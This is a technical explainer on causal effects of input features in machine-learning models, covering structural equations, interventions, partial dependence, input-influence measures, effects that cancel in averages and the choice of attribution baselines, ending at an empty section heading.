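# Causal effects of input features on model outputs, and what counterfactual flips can explain

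## Models, structural equations and interventions

A trained machine-learning model is a fixed mathematical function that takes a list of quantities, its input features, and returns an output. A credit model might take an applicant's income and bank balance and return a decision, while an image classifier takes the brightness of every pixel and returns a label. We write the function as f, the values of the features as x₁ to xₙ, and the output as y = f(x₁, …, xₙ).

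An applicant who is refused, or an engineer checking the system for errors, will want to know which features were responsible and how much each one mattered. When f is a short formula, anyone can read the answer from it. When f is a neural network with millions of parameters, the formula is too large for anyone to understand, and the practical alternative is to change an input and run the program again. Chattopadhyay, Manupriya and colleagues (2019) point out in *Neural Network Attributions* that a question about the effect of a feature on an output is a causal question. The formal theory of cause and effect, developed mainly in statistics, economics and computer science, therefore applies to it.

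### A loan decision as a set of equations

A made-up loan rule serves as the running example. Karimi, Schölkopf and Valera (2020), in *Algorithmic Recourse*, introduced it, and Beckers (2022), in *Causal Explanations and XAI*, enlarged it (XAI is short for explainable AI). A lender adds an applicant's income to five times the applicant's savings and grants the loan when the total exceeds 225,000. Savings depend in turn on income, because people in this imaginary world put aside 30 percent of what they earn, on top of an initial deposit:

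- savings := 0.3 × income + deposit
- loan := 1 if income + 5 × savings > 225,000, and 0 otherwise

The applicant earns 75,000 and started with a deposit of 2,500. Savings are therefore 22,500 + 2,500 = 25,000, and the score is 75,000 + 125,000 = 200,000. The score is 25,000 below the threshold, so the lender refuses the loan.

These two lines are the core of a structural causal model. The model has one equation for each variable it explains, which gives that variable's value in terms of other variables. Background factors represent whatever the equations leave unexplained. Income and deposit have no equations here, so their values come from outside the model, from things like the applicant's occupation or a gift from a relative. A full model also assigns probabilities to the background factors, and these probabilities are its only source of chance. Once the background factors are fixed,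 the equations give exactly one value for every other variable, provided no variable feeds back into itself.

The sign := marks a one-way assignment. Pearl (2009), in *Causal inference in statistics*, explains why it is needed with the example of a disease and its symptom. Let x be the severity of the disease, y the severity of the symptom and u everything else that affects the symptom, and write y = βx + u. This equation can be rearranged as x = (y − u)/β, which looks as if the symptom causes the disease. In the 1920s the geneticist Sewall Wright dealt with this problem by adding a diagram to the equations, with arrows from causes to effects. Missing arrows in such a diagram make stronger assumptions than the arrows that are drawn. An arrow from income to savings only allows for an influence, possibly a tiny one, whereas the absence of an arrow from savings to income rules one out. Pearl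 also requires each equation to describe a separate mechanism that would stay the same if another equation were changed. Without that condition, we couldn't work out how changing one part of the model affects the rest.

A feedforward neural network already has the form of a set of structural equations, because each unit computes its value from the units in the layer before. Chattopadhyay and colleagues substitute these equations into one another, layer by layer, until only y := f(x₁, …, xₙ) remains, with the inputs as causes and the output as effect. The inputs may still be correlated because they share background causes, as neighbouring pixels do when they show the same object, but the causal graph has no arrows from one input to another. Chattopadhyay and colleagues note that someone could paint over one patch of a picture without changing the pixels beside it.

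This is true of many programs, but not all. Some recurrent networks, which process a sequence step by step, take the output of one step as an input to the next, so earlier inputs affect later ones. The same is true of a language model that generates a text word by word and takes the words it has already generated as input.

### Setting a variable from outside

Beckers adds one more variable to the loan story. People with more than 1,000,000 in savings rent a safety deposit box at the bank:

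- box := 1 if savings > 1,000,000, and 0 otherwise

Savings on that scale bring the score above five million, so every applicant with a box gets a loan. Someone with only the bank's records would find that having a box always predicts getting a loan. But as Beckers says, it would be absurd to advise the refused applicant to rent one.

We can use the do-operator to show what is wrong with the advice. To work out the result of do(box = 1), we replace the equation for the box with box := 1, leave every other equation alone and solve the new set. The applicant's savings are still 25,000, the score is still 200,000 and the answer is still no. An intervention can change only the variable itself and whatever is downstream of it, and nothing in this model is downstream of the box. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causal Models* (2018) describes an intervention as a process that overrides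 the usual causes of one variable without interfering with the mechanisms behind the others. Randomized drug trials aim to do this by assigning the drug with a coin flip, so that education or health insurance no longer affects who takes it.

The box has no effect on the loan at all. More often a variable has some effect of its own and also shares a cause with the outcome, and then the data mix the two. Suppose that half of all patients with some illness have a severe case (Z = 1) and half a mild one (Z = 0). Nine in ten severe patients take a drug (X = 1), but only one in ten mild patients does. The number of days a patient stays ill is

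Y := 6 + 8Z − 2X,

so the drug shortens the illness by two days for everyone. Write E[Y | X = 1] for the average of Y among patients who happen to take the drug, and E[Y | do(X = 1)] for the average if somebody gave it to all patients.

| | Average days ill with the drug | Average days ill without it | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Patients as they come | 11.2 | 6.8 | 4.4 days longer |
| Drug set from outside | 8 | 10 | 2 days shorter |

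In the records the drug looks harmful, because nine-tenths of the people who take it are severe cases: 6 + 8 × 0.9 − 2 = 11.2. If everybody takes it, only half are severe: 6 + 8 × 0.5 − 2 = 8. The two averages have these general forms:

- E[Y | X = x] = Σ_z E[Y | X = x, Z = z] · P(Z = z | X = x)
- E[Y | do(X = x)] = Σ_z E[Y | X = x, Z = z] · P(Z = z)

The two lines differ only in how they weight each level of severity. The first uses the level's frequency among patients with X = x, because observing that a patient takes the drug is evidence about severity. The second uses its frequency among all patients, because giving a patient the drug provides no evidence about severity.

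The second formula uses only ordinary records, but it is correct only if Z affects both X and Y and is the only thing that does. Pearl (2018), in *Theoretical Impediments to Machine Learning With Seven Sparks from the Causal Revolution*, notes that no data on these three variables could refute this causal diagram. Its arrows join every pair of variables, and such a diagram is compatible with any pattern of correlations. Someone has to supply the causal assumption from knowledge of the subject or run an experiment.

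Confounding can also mislead anyone who studies a model through data on its inputs and outputs. Janzing, Minorics and Blöbaum (2019), in *Feature relevance quantification in explainable AI*, consider three features, X₁, X₂ and X₃, that share a common cause. Among cases with X₁ = x₁, the other two features also have unusual values, so the average output may differ from the overall average because of X₂ and X₃, even if X₁ has little or no effect. Setting X₁ from outside breaks its link with the other two features but leaves the link between X₂ and X₃ unchanged. This experiment is easier to do on a program than on a population of patients, because a researcher can enter a value and run the program.

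### Observation, intervention and the single case

Pearl sorts causal questions into three levels. Observational questions are about what one fact indicates about another, such as what a symptom indicates about a disease, and concern P(y | x). Interventional questions are about what would follow an action, such as whether my headache will go away if I take an aspirin, and concern P(y | do(x)). Counterfactual questions are about what would have happened if something in the past had been different, such as whether my headache would have gone away without the aspirin I took. They concern P(yₓ | x′, y′), the probability that Y would have been y had X been x, given that in fact X was x′ and Y was y′.

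A model that can answer counterfactual questions can also answer questions about observation and intervention, but a model that can answer those may not be able to answer counterfactual ones. *Multi-Level Causal Embeddings* (2026) states this rule in its usual current form, that each level contains the one below and does not in general reduce to it. The scheme remains standard, and *Generalizing Causal Decision-Making* (2026) matches its levels to branches of machine learning. It places supervised learning, which uses labelled examples, at the level of observation, and bandit algorithms, which learn by trying options and recording the results, at the level of intervention.

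The drug example shows why records do not settle questions about actions. Experiments do not settle counterfactual questions either, though the reason is less obvious. Suppose a perfectly run trial finds that one patient in ten dies with a treatment and one in ten dies without it. The treatment may do nothing, or it may kill some patients who would otherwise have lived and save just as many who would otherwise have died. The trial cannot distinguish these possibilities, because no patient can go through it both with and without the treatment. It therefore cannot show whether the treatment killed a particular patient.

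Structural equations can close this gap because they let us carry a person's background factors over from the actual case to the imagined one. We first infer the background factors from what happened, then replace the equation of the variable in question, and finally solve the equations again. For the loan applicant, the first step is to subtract 0.3 × 75,000 from savings of 25,000, which leaves a deposit of 2,500. Karimi and colleagues have no separate deposit variable and recover the same 2,500 as an unobserved background term. Either way, it belongs to this applicant and stays fixed in any counterfactual about them. The method requires strong assumptions. Karimi and colleagues assume that the equations are fully known, that we can run them backwards to a unique set of background factors, and that there are no hidden common causes.

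Structural equations are one of several ways to express such questions. *Causal Inference* (2025) reviews them alongside causal graphs and the potential-outcomes approach, which starts from the result each person would have under each treatment. It also mentions the statistician Philip Dawid's decision-theoretic approach, which uses no counterfactuals. Research on explaining models draws heavily on Pearl's structural equations, probably because a program already consists of assignments.

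Most of the difficulty with single cases disappears for a program. If its output depends only on the recorded input, there are no hidden background factors to infer. A researcher can change the value of one feature, keep the rest of the input and run the program again, which is impossible with a patient. If the program draws random numbers, the second run has to use the same ones. The result does not show what the same change would do to other inputs. Joshi, Mueller and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, make this point about research on the inner workings of language models, using refusals of harmful requests as their example. Finding that certain internal activity predicts refusal establishes a correlation. If overwriting that activity changes how often the model refuses, the researcher has found an effect over the prompts tested. For one prompt that got past the safeguards, a researcher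 may also find a change that would have produced a refusal, but this does not establish that the change would work on another prompt. Joshi and colleagues think that researchers in the field often have evidence of correlation but report it as if it showed control.

### The applicant and the application form

"Change the applicant's income" can mean raising the applicant's pay or typing a different number into the income field. Janzing and colleagues distinguish the two by writing X̃ⱼ for the true feature of a person or object and Xⱼ for the corresponding value that enters the program. In ordinary use the two are equal, because the true feature determines the entry. An intervention on the program sets Xⱼ directly, so that it no longer depends on X̃ⱼ, and leaves X̃ⱼ unchanged.

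Once the true features are distinguished from the program's inputs, the causal relations among the true features no longer matter for questions about the program. Income may raise savings, savings may raise income, or both may depend on age. In each case, changing the number in the income field leaves the savings field at 25,000. The only causal fact that Janzing and colleagues need is that the inputs cause the output. This holds even when the program reverses the real causal direction. A disease causes its symptoms, but in a diagnostic program the symptom entries cause the output "disease", which is a state of the program, not of the patient.

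However, the answers concern only the program. *Algorithmic recourse under imperfect causal knowledge* (2020) illustrates the contrast with two diagrams. In the first, the features are inputs to a fixed classifier that can be changed independently, and in the second, they influence one another as they do in the world. A person deciding what to do next needs the second diagram, since a real rise in income would also raise savings.

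An input can affect a model's output even when the feature it records has no effect on the decision the model predicts. For example, a separate program trained on the bank's records to predict its decisions might pick up the pattern that people with a deposit box get loans. Entering a 1 in the refused applicant's box field would then change the program's prediction to "granted". An auditor would want to know about that effect, even though renting an actual box has no effect on the bank's decision.

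Authors disagree about whether to call the auditor's finding causal. Beckers classes feature attribution as "purely associational", suitable for explaining a model's behaviour, and reserves the word "causal" for explanations that can guide action in the world. Janzing and colleagues, like Chattopadhyay and colleagues, treat setting an input as an ordinary intervention. Their usage fits the definition of the do-operator better, since overwriting an entry replaces one equation with a constant. Much of the disagreement, however, arises because one side is discussing the program and the other is discussing the world it describes.

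## The average causal effect of a feature on a model's output

Suppose a program applies the lender's rule to two entries on a form, income and savings, and returns 1 for a loan and 0 for a refusal. The refused applicant's entries are 75,000 and 25,000. If someone changes the income entry to 110,000 and leaves savings alone, the score rises from 200,000 to 235,000 and the output changes from 0 to 1. If they enter 90,000 instead, the score rises to only 215,000 and the output stays at 0.

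The individual effect of setting feature i to the value a is the difference between the two runs:

individual effect = f(x with xᵢ set to a) − f(x)

For this applicant it is 1 when a = 110,000 and 0 when a = 90,000. It measures whether one particular change to this applicant's input would have altered the decision.

Many explanation methods for neural networks use the gradient, the rate at which the output changes when one feature changes by a tiny amount. Chattopadhyay and colleagues show that a gradient is a special kind of individual effect, namely the change in output when the feature increases from its current value by ε, divided by ε, as ε shrinks to zero. For the refused applicant, the gradient of the decision is 0 because one extra unit of income makes no difference, although 35,000 extra would get the loan approved.

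Individual effects also depend on the other features. If f = x₁x₂ and the input is (5, 1000), the gradient is 1,000 for x₁ and 5 for x₂. Chattopadhyay and colleagues regard this dependence as a bias, but 1,000 correctly describes the effect of small changes to x₁ at that input. It is misleading only as a description of x₁ in general.

For a general description, we can set the feature to the same value in every case and average the outputs. This is the interventional expectation:

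E[Y | do(Xᵢ = a)] = the average of f(a, other features) when the other features vary as they do in the population

Take four applicants with savings of 10,000, 20,000, 30,000 and 40,000, and enter the same income for all of them.

| Income entered for all four | Loans granted | Interventional expectation | Average causal effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | −0.5 |
| 50,000 | 1 | 0.25 | −0.25 |
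| 100,000 | 2 | 0.5 | 0 |
| 150,000 | 3 | 0.75 | +0.25 |
| 200,000 | 4 | 1 | +0.5 |

The third column shows the interventional expectation, which is how often the program would grant a loan if everyone's form showed this income. The last column shows the average causal effect, which is that expectation minus a reference level of 0.5, the mean of the five expectations. The effect of 0 at an income of 100,000 means that the program would grant loans at the reference rate if everyone's form showed that income, not that income is irrelevant.

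When a feature has only two values, its average causal effect is usually defined as E[Y | do(X = 1)] − E[Y | do(X = 0)], as in a drug trial. Most neural network inputs are continuous, so researchers have to choose a reference to subtract. Chattopadhyay and colleagues use the average of the interventional expectation over the feature's whole range, weighting all values equally. *Towards Learning and Explaining Indirect Causal Effects in Neural Networks* (2023) instead uses the interventional expectation at one chosen value.

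### Partial dependence

Statisticians were already plotting the third column of that table before anyone connected it with causal theory. In 2001 Jerome Friedman introduced the partial dependence plot as a way to look inside complicated prediction models. To draw one, an analyst enters the value a for one feature in every row of the data, averages the model's predictions, and repeats this for other values of a. Goldstein, Kapelner and colleagues (2013), in *Peeking Inside the Black Box*, write the estimate as

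(1/N) Σⱼ f(a, other features of row j)

The interventional expectation weights each combination of the other features by its probability after the intervention, P(other features | do(Xᵢ = a)). If no input causes another, replacing the equation for Xᵢ doesn't change the equations for the other inputs. Their joint distribution is then still P(other features), so averaging the model's output over the rows of the data, with Xᵢ set to a, estimates the interventional expectation. Chattopadhyay and colleagues prove that the intervention leaves this distribution unchanged for feedforward networks, even when the inputs are correlated.

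The result differs from the average output among cases with Xᵢ = a. Among actual applicants in the loan story, the average score rises by 2.5 for each extra unit of income, because savings rise too (assuming that deposits don't vary with income). The partial dependence curve rises by 1, the weight the program gives to the income field. Zhao and Hastie (2019), in *Causal Interpretations of Black-Box Models*, state that when a model is the sum of a function of one feature and a function of the rest, partial dependence, unlike the conditional average, recovers the first function up to a constant.

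Zhao and Hastie also noticed that Friedman's formula is the same as Pearl's adjustment formula, which gave the drug's true effect from patients' records. A partial dependence plot might therefore show how a feature affects the outcome in the world. For this reading, they require a model that predicts well and a causal diagram in which none of the other features is downstream of the plotted one. The other features must also block every path that links the plotted feature to the outcome through a shared cause.

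Zhao and Hastie tried this on house prices in 506 areas around Boston, using three kinds of model and plotting predicted price against nitric oxide pollution. Predicted prices hardly changed until pollution reached about 0.67 on the dataset's scale, where they dropped. Zhao and Hastie could not tell whether the drop reflected a causal effect of pollution or remaining confounding. This uncertainty doesn't arise if the question is only how the three models respond to the pollution value they are given.

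When features influence one another in the world, the plot leaves out part of a feature's effect. *Causal Dependence Plots* (Loftus, Bynum and Hansen, 2023) proves that the plot shows only the natural direct effect, the part that does not pass through other features. Even for questions about the program, entering the same value in every row can create combinations of features that no real case has.

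### Quantitative input influence

Datta, Sen and Zick published an intervention-based measure for machine-learning systems in 2016, three years before the work of Chattopadhyay and colleagues. In *Algorithmic Transparency via Quantitative Input Influence*, they asked how an outsider who can run a decision system, but not see inside it, could measure which inputs it uses. In their example, a moving company's hiring program receives each applicant's gender and ability to lift heavy weights. The two are correlated, and the program approves 20 percent of the women. Replacing every woman's gender entry with a random value doesn't change the number approved, but doing the same with lifting ability increases it. So the program uses lifting ability and not gender, which could matter in a discrimination case.

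The general measure has three ingredients: a quantity of interest Q, such as the approval rate among women, the data as they are, and a copy of the data in which input i has a value drawn at random from its usual distribution. The influence of the input is

Q(actual data) − Q(data with input i replaced at random)

If Q is the average output over everyone, the second term is the interventional expectation averaged over the values the feature usually takes. It resembles the reference level that Chattopadhyay and colleagues later used, except that they weight all values in the range equally.

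Datta and colleagues call a feature pivotal for a person when randomly replacing its value changes that person's classification. They compute the probability of this for each person. Averaging that probability over everyone counts changes in both directions, so one person's change from refusal to approval does not cancel another's change from approval to refusal.

They compared their influence measure with ordinary statistics on census data, used to predict whether someone earns more than $50,000, and on a youth survey, used to predict a history of arrests. For each of four types of classifier, they trained one version with gender as an input and one without. For logistic regression on the census data, the correlation between gender and the output was 0.218 with gender included and 0.215 without it. The influence measure fell from 0.036 to exactly 0, which follows from its definition, since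 a program's output can't depend on an input it never receives. The correlation, however, barely changed, so an auditor who relied on it could not have told the two programs apart.

In the same data, replacing any single feature at random had no influence on the classification for more than half of the 19,537 people evaluated. Datta and colleagues therefore extended the measure to sets of features that change together.

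### Computing the average effect in a neural network

The direct way to find an interventional expectation is to set the feature to a in every row of the training data, run the network on each row, and average the outputs. An analyst has to repeat this for every feature and every value of a, and with many inputs the averages can vary a lot from sample to sample. Chattopadhyay and colleagues wanted a method that required less computation.

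After substituting out the hidden units, they approximate the resulting function f near the average input. Let μ be the list of average feature values, with μᵢ replaced by a. A second-order Taylor expansion describes f near μ by its value, its slope and its curvature:

f(x) ≈ f(μ) + ∇f(μ)ᵀ(x − μ) + ½ (x − μ)ᵀ H (x − μ)

H is the Hessian, the table of second derivatives of f at μ. Taking the average of both sides removes the slope term, because deviations from the mean average to zero. What remains is

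E[Y | do(Xᵢ = a)] ≈ f(μ) + ½ Σⱼ Σₖ Hⱼₖ Cov(xⱼ, xₖ)

The covariances measure how the other features vary together. Since the intervention doesn't affect those features, an analyst can compute their means and covariances once from the training data. The analyst then sets every covariance involving feature i to zero, because that feature no longer varies.

For example, let f = x₁x₂x₃, where x₂ and x₃ both have mean 2 and their covariance is 1, and set x₁ to 3. The first term, the output at the mean, is 3 × 2 × 2 = 12. The second derivative with respect to x₂ and x₃ is 3, so the second term is ½ × (3 × 1 + 3 × 1) = 3. The sum, 15, is the exact average output, because the average of x₂x₃ is 2 × 2 + 1 = 5 and 3 × 5 = 15.

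The derivation assumes that activation functions, which turn a unit's weighted input into its output, are smooth. But one of the networks in the experiments uses ReLU units, which return their input when it is positive and 0 otherwise. The second derivative of a ReLU unit is zero everywhere except at the kink, so in a network made only of ReLU units the covariance term vanishes and the approximation is the output at one averaged input. For example, if f = max(0, x₁ + x₂), x₁ is 0.5, and x₂ is +1 or −1 with equal probability, the true average is (1.5 + 0)/2 = 0.75, but the approximation gives 0.5.

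Computing the Hessian of a large network takes a lot of computation, but the formula uses only the sum of its entries weighted by the covariances. Chattopadhyay and colleagues estimate that sum by evaluating the network slightly to either side of μ along the main directions in which the data vary. On a network with four hidden layers trained on MNIST, a standard dataset of handwritten digits, this cut the time per computation from 3.04 to 0.04 seconds, and the results matched the exact ones almost perfectly.

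The last step is to fit a polynomial, called a causal regressor, to the interventional expectations computed at evenly spaced values of a. A Bayesian procedure chooses the polynomial's order and guards against overfitting. It also gives a variance at each point, and a large variance means that more values of a are needed. Integrating the curve over the feature's range gives the reference level. The average causal effect of any value can then be calculated from the curve without running the network again.

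When a recurrent network's outputs are fed back as inputs, the means and covariances in the training data no longer apply after an intervention. Chattopadhyay and colleagues therefore set the chosen input to a in each training sequence, let the network generate what follows, and compute the means and covariances from these new sequences. This takes more computation, because the network has to run over the whole training set for every value of a. They avoid some of that computation by using gradients to estimate how far back in time an input can still strongly affect the output. A recurrent network whose outputs aren't fed back as inputs can be unrolled in time and treated like a feedforward one.

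### What the method found in trained networks

The simplest test used the Iris data, which contain four measurements of each flower from three species. The curves showed that small petals move the network's output towards setosa, medium petals towards versicolor and large ones towards virginica. A decision tree trained on the same data split the species at similar petal widths. This agreement is a reasonable check, but an easy one, because simple thresholds separate the three species almost perfectly.

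A second test used artificial sequences of 10 to 15 numbers. The first three numbers were either all near +1 (class 1) or all near −1 (class 0), with equal probability, and the rest were noise around 0. A small recurrent network with one hidden unit classified the sequences with 98.94 percent accuracy. Only the first three inputs determine the class, but the causal attributions were positive for the first two and 0 for the third. Integrated gradients, another method, which adds up gradients between a reference input and the actual one, gave positive values to all three.

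To find out which method was right, Chattopadhyay and colleagues replaced each of the three inputs in turn with random noise centred on 0 and counted how many predictions changed across a million sequences.

| Input replaced by noise | Predictions changed per million |
|---|---|
| First | 1,956 |
| Second | 9 |
| Third | 0 |

They concluded that the network does not use the third input. That conclusion depends heavily on the noise test, because their attribution maps display only positive values, so a displayed 0 could mean either no effect or a negative one. In the noise test, the original inputs lie near +1 or −1 and the replacements near 0, so an input moves only about halfway towards the value it has in the other class. For example, a rule might answer "class 1" whenever x₁ + x₂ + 3x₃ is above 0. With all three inputs at 1, the total is 5. Replacing the third by 0 lowers the total to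 2 and leaves the answer unchanged, but replacing it by −1 lowers the total to −1 and changes the answer. This rule depends more on its third input than on the other two combined, but replacing that input by 0 would not reveal this.

Even noise in the first input, which mattered most, changed only about one prediction in 500. "No effect" here means that noise of this size in one input at a time changed no decisions.

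In a harder case, Chattopadhyay and colleagues trained a recurrent network on a public NASA dataset to predict a plane's trajectory, feeding each output back in as the next input. They then examined a flight that the data recorder report described as anomalous. The runway was slippery, the pilot could not brake in time, and the plane accelerated sharply after touchdown. They found that sideways and forward acceleration, pitch and roll up to seven seconds earlier strongly affected the predicted sideways acceleration 60 seconds after touchdown. A normal flight showed no such pattern, and integrated gradients did not clearly distinguish the two flights.

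Chattopadhyay and colleagues say that the results strongly agree with the report. But the comparison involves only two flights, and the report describes why the plane behaved as it did, while the attributions describe how a network's predictions respond to its inputs. The agreement is encouraging, but it can't confirm that the effects were computed correctly.

A final experiment had more reliable correct answers to check against. It used a network trained to generate images of handwritten digits from a set of controls, including one switch for each digit. As expected, turning on a digit's switch had a positive average effect on the pixels where that digit appears. Among the other controls, one seemed to rotate the digit 8 and another to change its size, while the rest had no visible effect. The generated images confirmed this.

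### Effects that cancel in the average

All these results are averages, and a feature's average effect can be zero even when changing the feature changes the output in every case. For example, let f = x₁ XOR x₂, which is 1 when the two inputs differ and 0 when they are equal, and let a fair coin determine x₂. Changing x₁ from 0 to 1 raises f by 1 when x₂ = 0 and lowers it by 1 when x₂ = 1, so the average effect is zero.

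| | x₂ = 0 | x₂ = 1 | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| x₁ set to 0 | 0 | 1 | ½ |
| x₁ set to 1 | 1 | 0 | ½ |
| Effect of changing x₁ from 0 to 1 | +1 | −1 | 0 |

The interventional expectation is ½ for every value of x₁, so the average causal effect of x₁ is 0, even though changing x₁ always changes the output. Chattopadhyay and colleagues write that a feature's causal effect is 0 if the interventional expectation is the same for all values of the feature. This is correct for the average effect they define, but it doesn't mean that the program ignores the feature.

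The average also depends on the population, even when the program stays the same. If x₂ is 1 in nine cases out of ten, the average effect of changing x₁ from 0 to 1 is 0.1 − 0.9 = −0.8. If x₂ is 1 in one case out of ten, the average effect is +0.8. The pivotal probability of Datta and colleagues avoids the cancellation of positive and negative effects. If a fair coin also supplies the replacement for x₁, the replacement changes the output half the time.

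Cancellation also occurs outside logical puzzles. Goldstein and colleagues simulated 1,000 cases in which the outcome falls by 5 for each unit increase in a feature X₂ when another feature, X₃, is negative, and rises by 5 when X₃ is zero or more. They fitted a standard prediction model, and its partial dependence plot for X₂ was almost flat. They propose drawing a curve for each case as well as the average. Each of these individual conditional expectation curves shows the model's output for one case as the chosen feature varies. The partial dependence curve is their average. In the simulation, about half of the individual curves slope up and half slope down.

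They found a milder form of the same thing in the Boston data. The average curve for the age of an area's houses was nearly flat, but colouring the individual curves by the number of rooms showed that the predicted price rose with age in areas of larger houses and fell with age in areas of smaller ones. Such differences are easier to see when all curves start from the same point. Goldstein and colleagues also plot the slope of each curve, and the standard deviation of these slopes shows where in the feature's range its effect differs between cases. If a feature acts independently of all others, this standard deviation is zero. In the XOR example, the effects of changing x₁ have a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1.

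Reporting the spread or the individual curves is now common advice. *Explainable Machine Learning in Healthcare* (2026) warns clinical researchers that averaging can hide differences between subgroups, and recommends adding individual curves or separate plots for each level of a second feature. Two recent papers automate the search for such subgroups. *Interpretability-by-Design with Accurate Locally Additive Models and Conditional Feature Effects* (2026) uses the spread of individual effects around their mean to find regions of the data where a feature needs a separate effect. *GRANITE* (2026) divides the data so that individual and average curves agree within each region. For XOR, splitting the cases by x₂ gives one group in which the effect of x₁ is always +1 and another in which it is always −1.

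Another approach is to measure the interaction directly. *Woodelf++* (2026) presents a fast algorithm for models built from decision trees, which computes partial dependence for one or more features and separates joint effects from individual ones. For two features, the interaction is the partial dependence on both, minus the partial dependence on each, plus the overall average output. For XOR, if each feature is equally likely to be 0 or 1, the interaction at x₁ = 1, x₂ = 0 is 1 − ½ − ½ + ½ = ½. The output there is 1 and the overall average is ½, so the interaction accounts for the whole difference and neither feature contributes anything alone.

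*On Measuring Intrinsic Causal Attributions in Deep Neural Networks* (Saha, Rathore and colleagues, 2025) relates a different measure of causal contribution to Sobol' indices, which divide up the variance of the output. Using variances isn't enough to solve the XOR problem. The first-order Sobol' index of x₁ is still 0, because it measures only how the average output varies with x₁. The total index, which includes interactions, is 1.

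An interaction value still doesn't show how two features combine. *How do features act in an individual prediction?* (Oh, 2026) compares two programs, each with two inputs that are high or low with equal probability. The first program returns 1 if either input is high. In the example, both are high, so the other input makes x₁ unnecessary. The second program returns 1 only if both inputs are high. In the example, only x₁ is high, so the other input prevents x₁ from having any effect. The interaction value is −0.25 in both cases.

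Oh therefore measures each feature twice. The standalone effect is the average change in output when the feature's value is put into randomly chosen cases, which equals the partial dependence minus the average output. The in-context effect is the actual output minus the average output when values from other cases replace the feature's value. Their difference is the interaction. Oh also checks the effect of the remaining features without this one, and can then label the feature as, for instance, amplified, redundant, switched off or reversed by its context. For XOR at the input (1, 0), the standalone effect of x₁ is 0, the in-context effect is ½ and the label is "amplified".

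On trained models with known structure, these labels correctly identified redundant features 74 percent of the time and switched-off features 76 percent of the time. Interaction values alone could not distinguish the two. Oh's method was slightly worse than specialised methods at finding which pairs of features interact. Its labels also depend on how large an effect the user considers relevant. Applied to a model of medical insurance charges, the method showed that smoking has a large standalone effect and that the interaction part changes sign at a body-mass index of 30.

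## The reference value an effect is measured against

The refused loan applicant earns 75,000. Compared with an income of 50,000, this raises the score by 25,000 and counts in favour of the loan. Compared with an income of 100,000, it lowers the score by 25,000 and counts against it. Both statements are true of the same program and the same applicant. (The decision is a refusal at all three incomes, because 100,000 brings the score to exactly 225,000 and the rule requires more than that.)

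The question "Why did the program refuse this applicant?" has no definite answer until someone specifies what to compare the refusal with. *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks* (Sundararajan, Taly and Yan, 2017) draws an analogy with ordinary blame, in which people implicitly compare what happened with what would have happened without the cause. For a neural network, the paper uses a baseline to represent the absence of the cause. A baseline is an input that supplies a reference value for every feature. Applicants usually compare refusal with approval, but the computation needs a specific input to compare with theirs, and many inputs would have led to approval.

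The reference can also change which feature matters most. *Towards Better Understanding of Gradient-Based Attribution Methods for Deep Neural Networks* (Ancona, Öztireli and colleagues, 2017) gives the example of two investments, x₁ and x₂, that together grow to 1.05x₁ + 10x₂ in ten years. Suppose x₁ is 100,000 dollars and x₂ is 1,000. An accountant explaining the final capital needs to compare each investment with investing nothing, and by that comparison the first contributed 105,000 dollars and the second only 10,000. But an investor deciding where to put new money needs to know the effect of one extra dollar, which adds 10 dollars if it goes into the second investment and 1.05 if it goes into the first.

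### Kinds of baseline

Most reference values in use belong to one of five kinds.

| Reference value | Question | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| A fixed value, such as zero or a black image | What difference does the actual value make, compared with zero? | Zero may be a real value with a meaning of its own |
| The mean | What difference does it make that this case isn't average? | The average may not describe any possible case |
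| A point on the decision boundary | What moved the output away from undecided? | There are many such points, and they give different answers |
| A similar case with the other outcome | What separates this case from that one? | Features that the two cases share get no credit |
| An average over many values | How does this value compare with the others the feature could have had? | The answer depends on the range and the weights |

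Zero is a popular baseline because it is easy to enter and seems to mean "nothing there". *Visualizing the Impact of Feature Attribution Baselines* (Sturmfels, Lundberg and Lee, 2020) uses a medical example to show how this can go wrong. A model has correctly learned that very low blood sugar is dangerous, and a patient's record shows a level of 0. Such a level would be fatal, but with a baseline of 0, blood sugar gets an importance of exactly 0, because a feature at its reference value can't explain a difference from the reference. The arithmetic is right, and the mistake is to treat 0 as "not measured" when the model treats it as a measurement.

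The meaning of zero also depends on the units. A temperature of 0 is ordinary winter weather in Celsius but absolute zero in kelvin. Two networks, each using one of these scales, could make identical predictions and still get different attributions from a zero baseline. Chattopadhyay and colleagues cite earlier work that found almost all attribution methods are sensitive to constant shifts in the input. An analyst can avoid this problem by converting the baseline along with the data, but still has to decide which temperature the baseline should represent.

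The mean doesn't have this problem with units, but a list of averages may not describe any real applicant. If half the applicants have a safety deposit box, the mean is half a box per applicant, which matches none of them.

Chattopadhyay and colleagues write that a point on the decision boundary would be ideal, because the prediction there is neutral. But the boundary can contain many points, and the choice among them can change which feature accounts for a refusal. Under the loan rule, an applicant with an income of 100,000 and savings of 25,000 is exactly on the boundary, and so is one with an income of 75,000 and savings of 30,000. The refused applicant's whole shortfall of 25,000 points comes from income if the first is the reference, and from savings if the second is.

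*FRInGe* (Martino and Tschiatschek, 2026) defines the reference as a prediction instead of an input, normally one that gives every class the same probability. A user can also choose a tie between two classes, which suits a question like "why a wolf rather than a husky?". Starting from the actual image, the method changes the pixels in small steps that move the network's prediction towards the reference, and adds up the gradients along the way. On six image classifiers, it clearly improved one benchmark score and was competitive on others. Many images can produce the reference prediction, and the size and smoothness of the steps influence which one the method reaches. The attributions add up to the difference between the network's outputs for the original image and for that endpoint, so the explanation still involves a particular reference image.

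The most relevant reference is often a similar case with the other outcome. If a rejected applicant is compared with an approved one who has the same savings but an income of 110,000, the difference in outcome is attributed entirely to income, even though higher savings would also have secured the loan.

The last option is to average over values, as Chattopadhyay and colleagues do with equal weights over the feature's range. The sign of an effect can then depend on the range chosen, even if the model stays the same. Suppose a feature has weight w in a linear model. If the range is 0 to 1, the average value is 0.5, and the effect of the value 0.7 is 0.7w − 0.5w = +0.2w. If the range is 0 to 2, the average is 1, and the effect of the same value is 0.7w − w = −0.3w.

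The same thing happens with the four loan applicants whose incomes were set to values between 0 and 200,000, which gave a reference level of 0.5. Extending the range to 400,000, in the same steps of 50,000, raises the reference level to 0.72, because everyone gets a loan at 200,000 and above. The average causal effect of an income of 100,000 then falls from 0 to −0.22. So if an analyst takes the range from the data, including one very rich applicant can shift every effect.

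Subtracting a different reference level moves the whole curve up or down by the same amount, so it doesn't change the differences between values. An income of 150,000 still gets 0.25 more than an income of 100,000. Plotting the interventional expectation itself doesn't require a reference level.

### Integrated gradients

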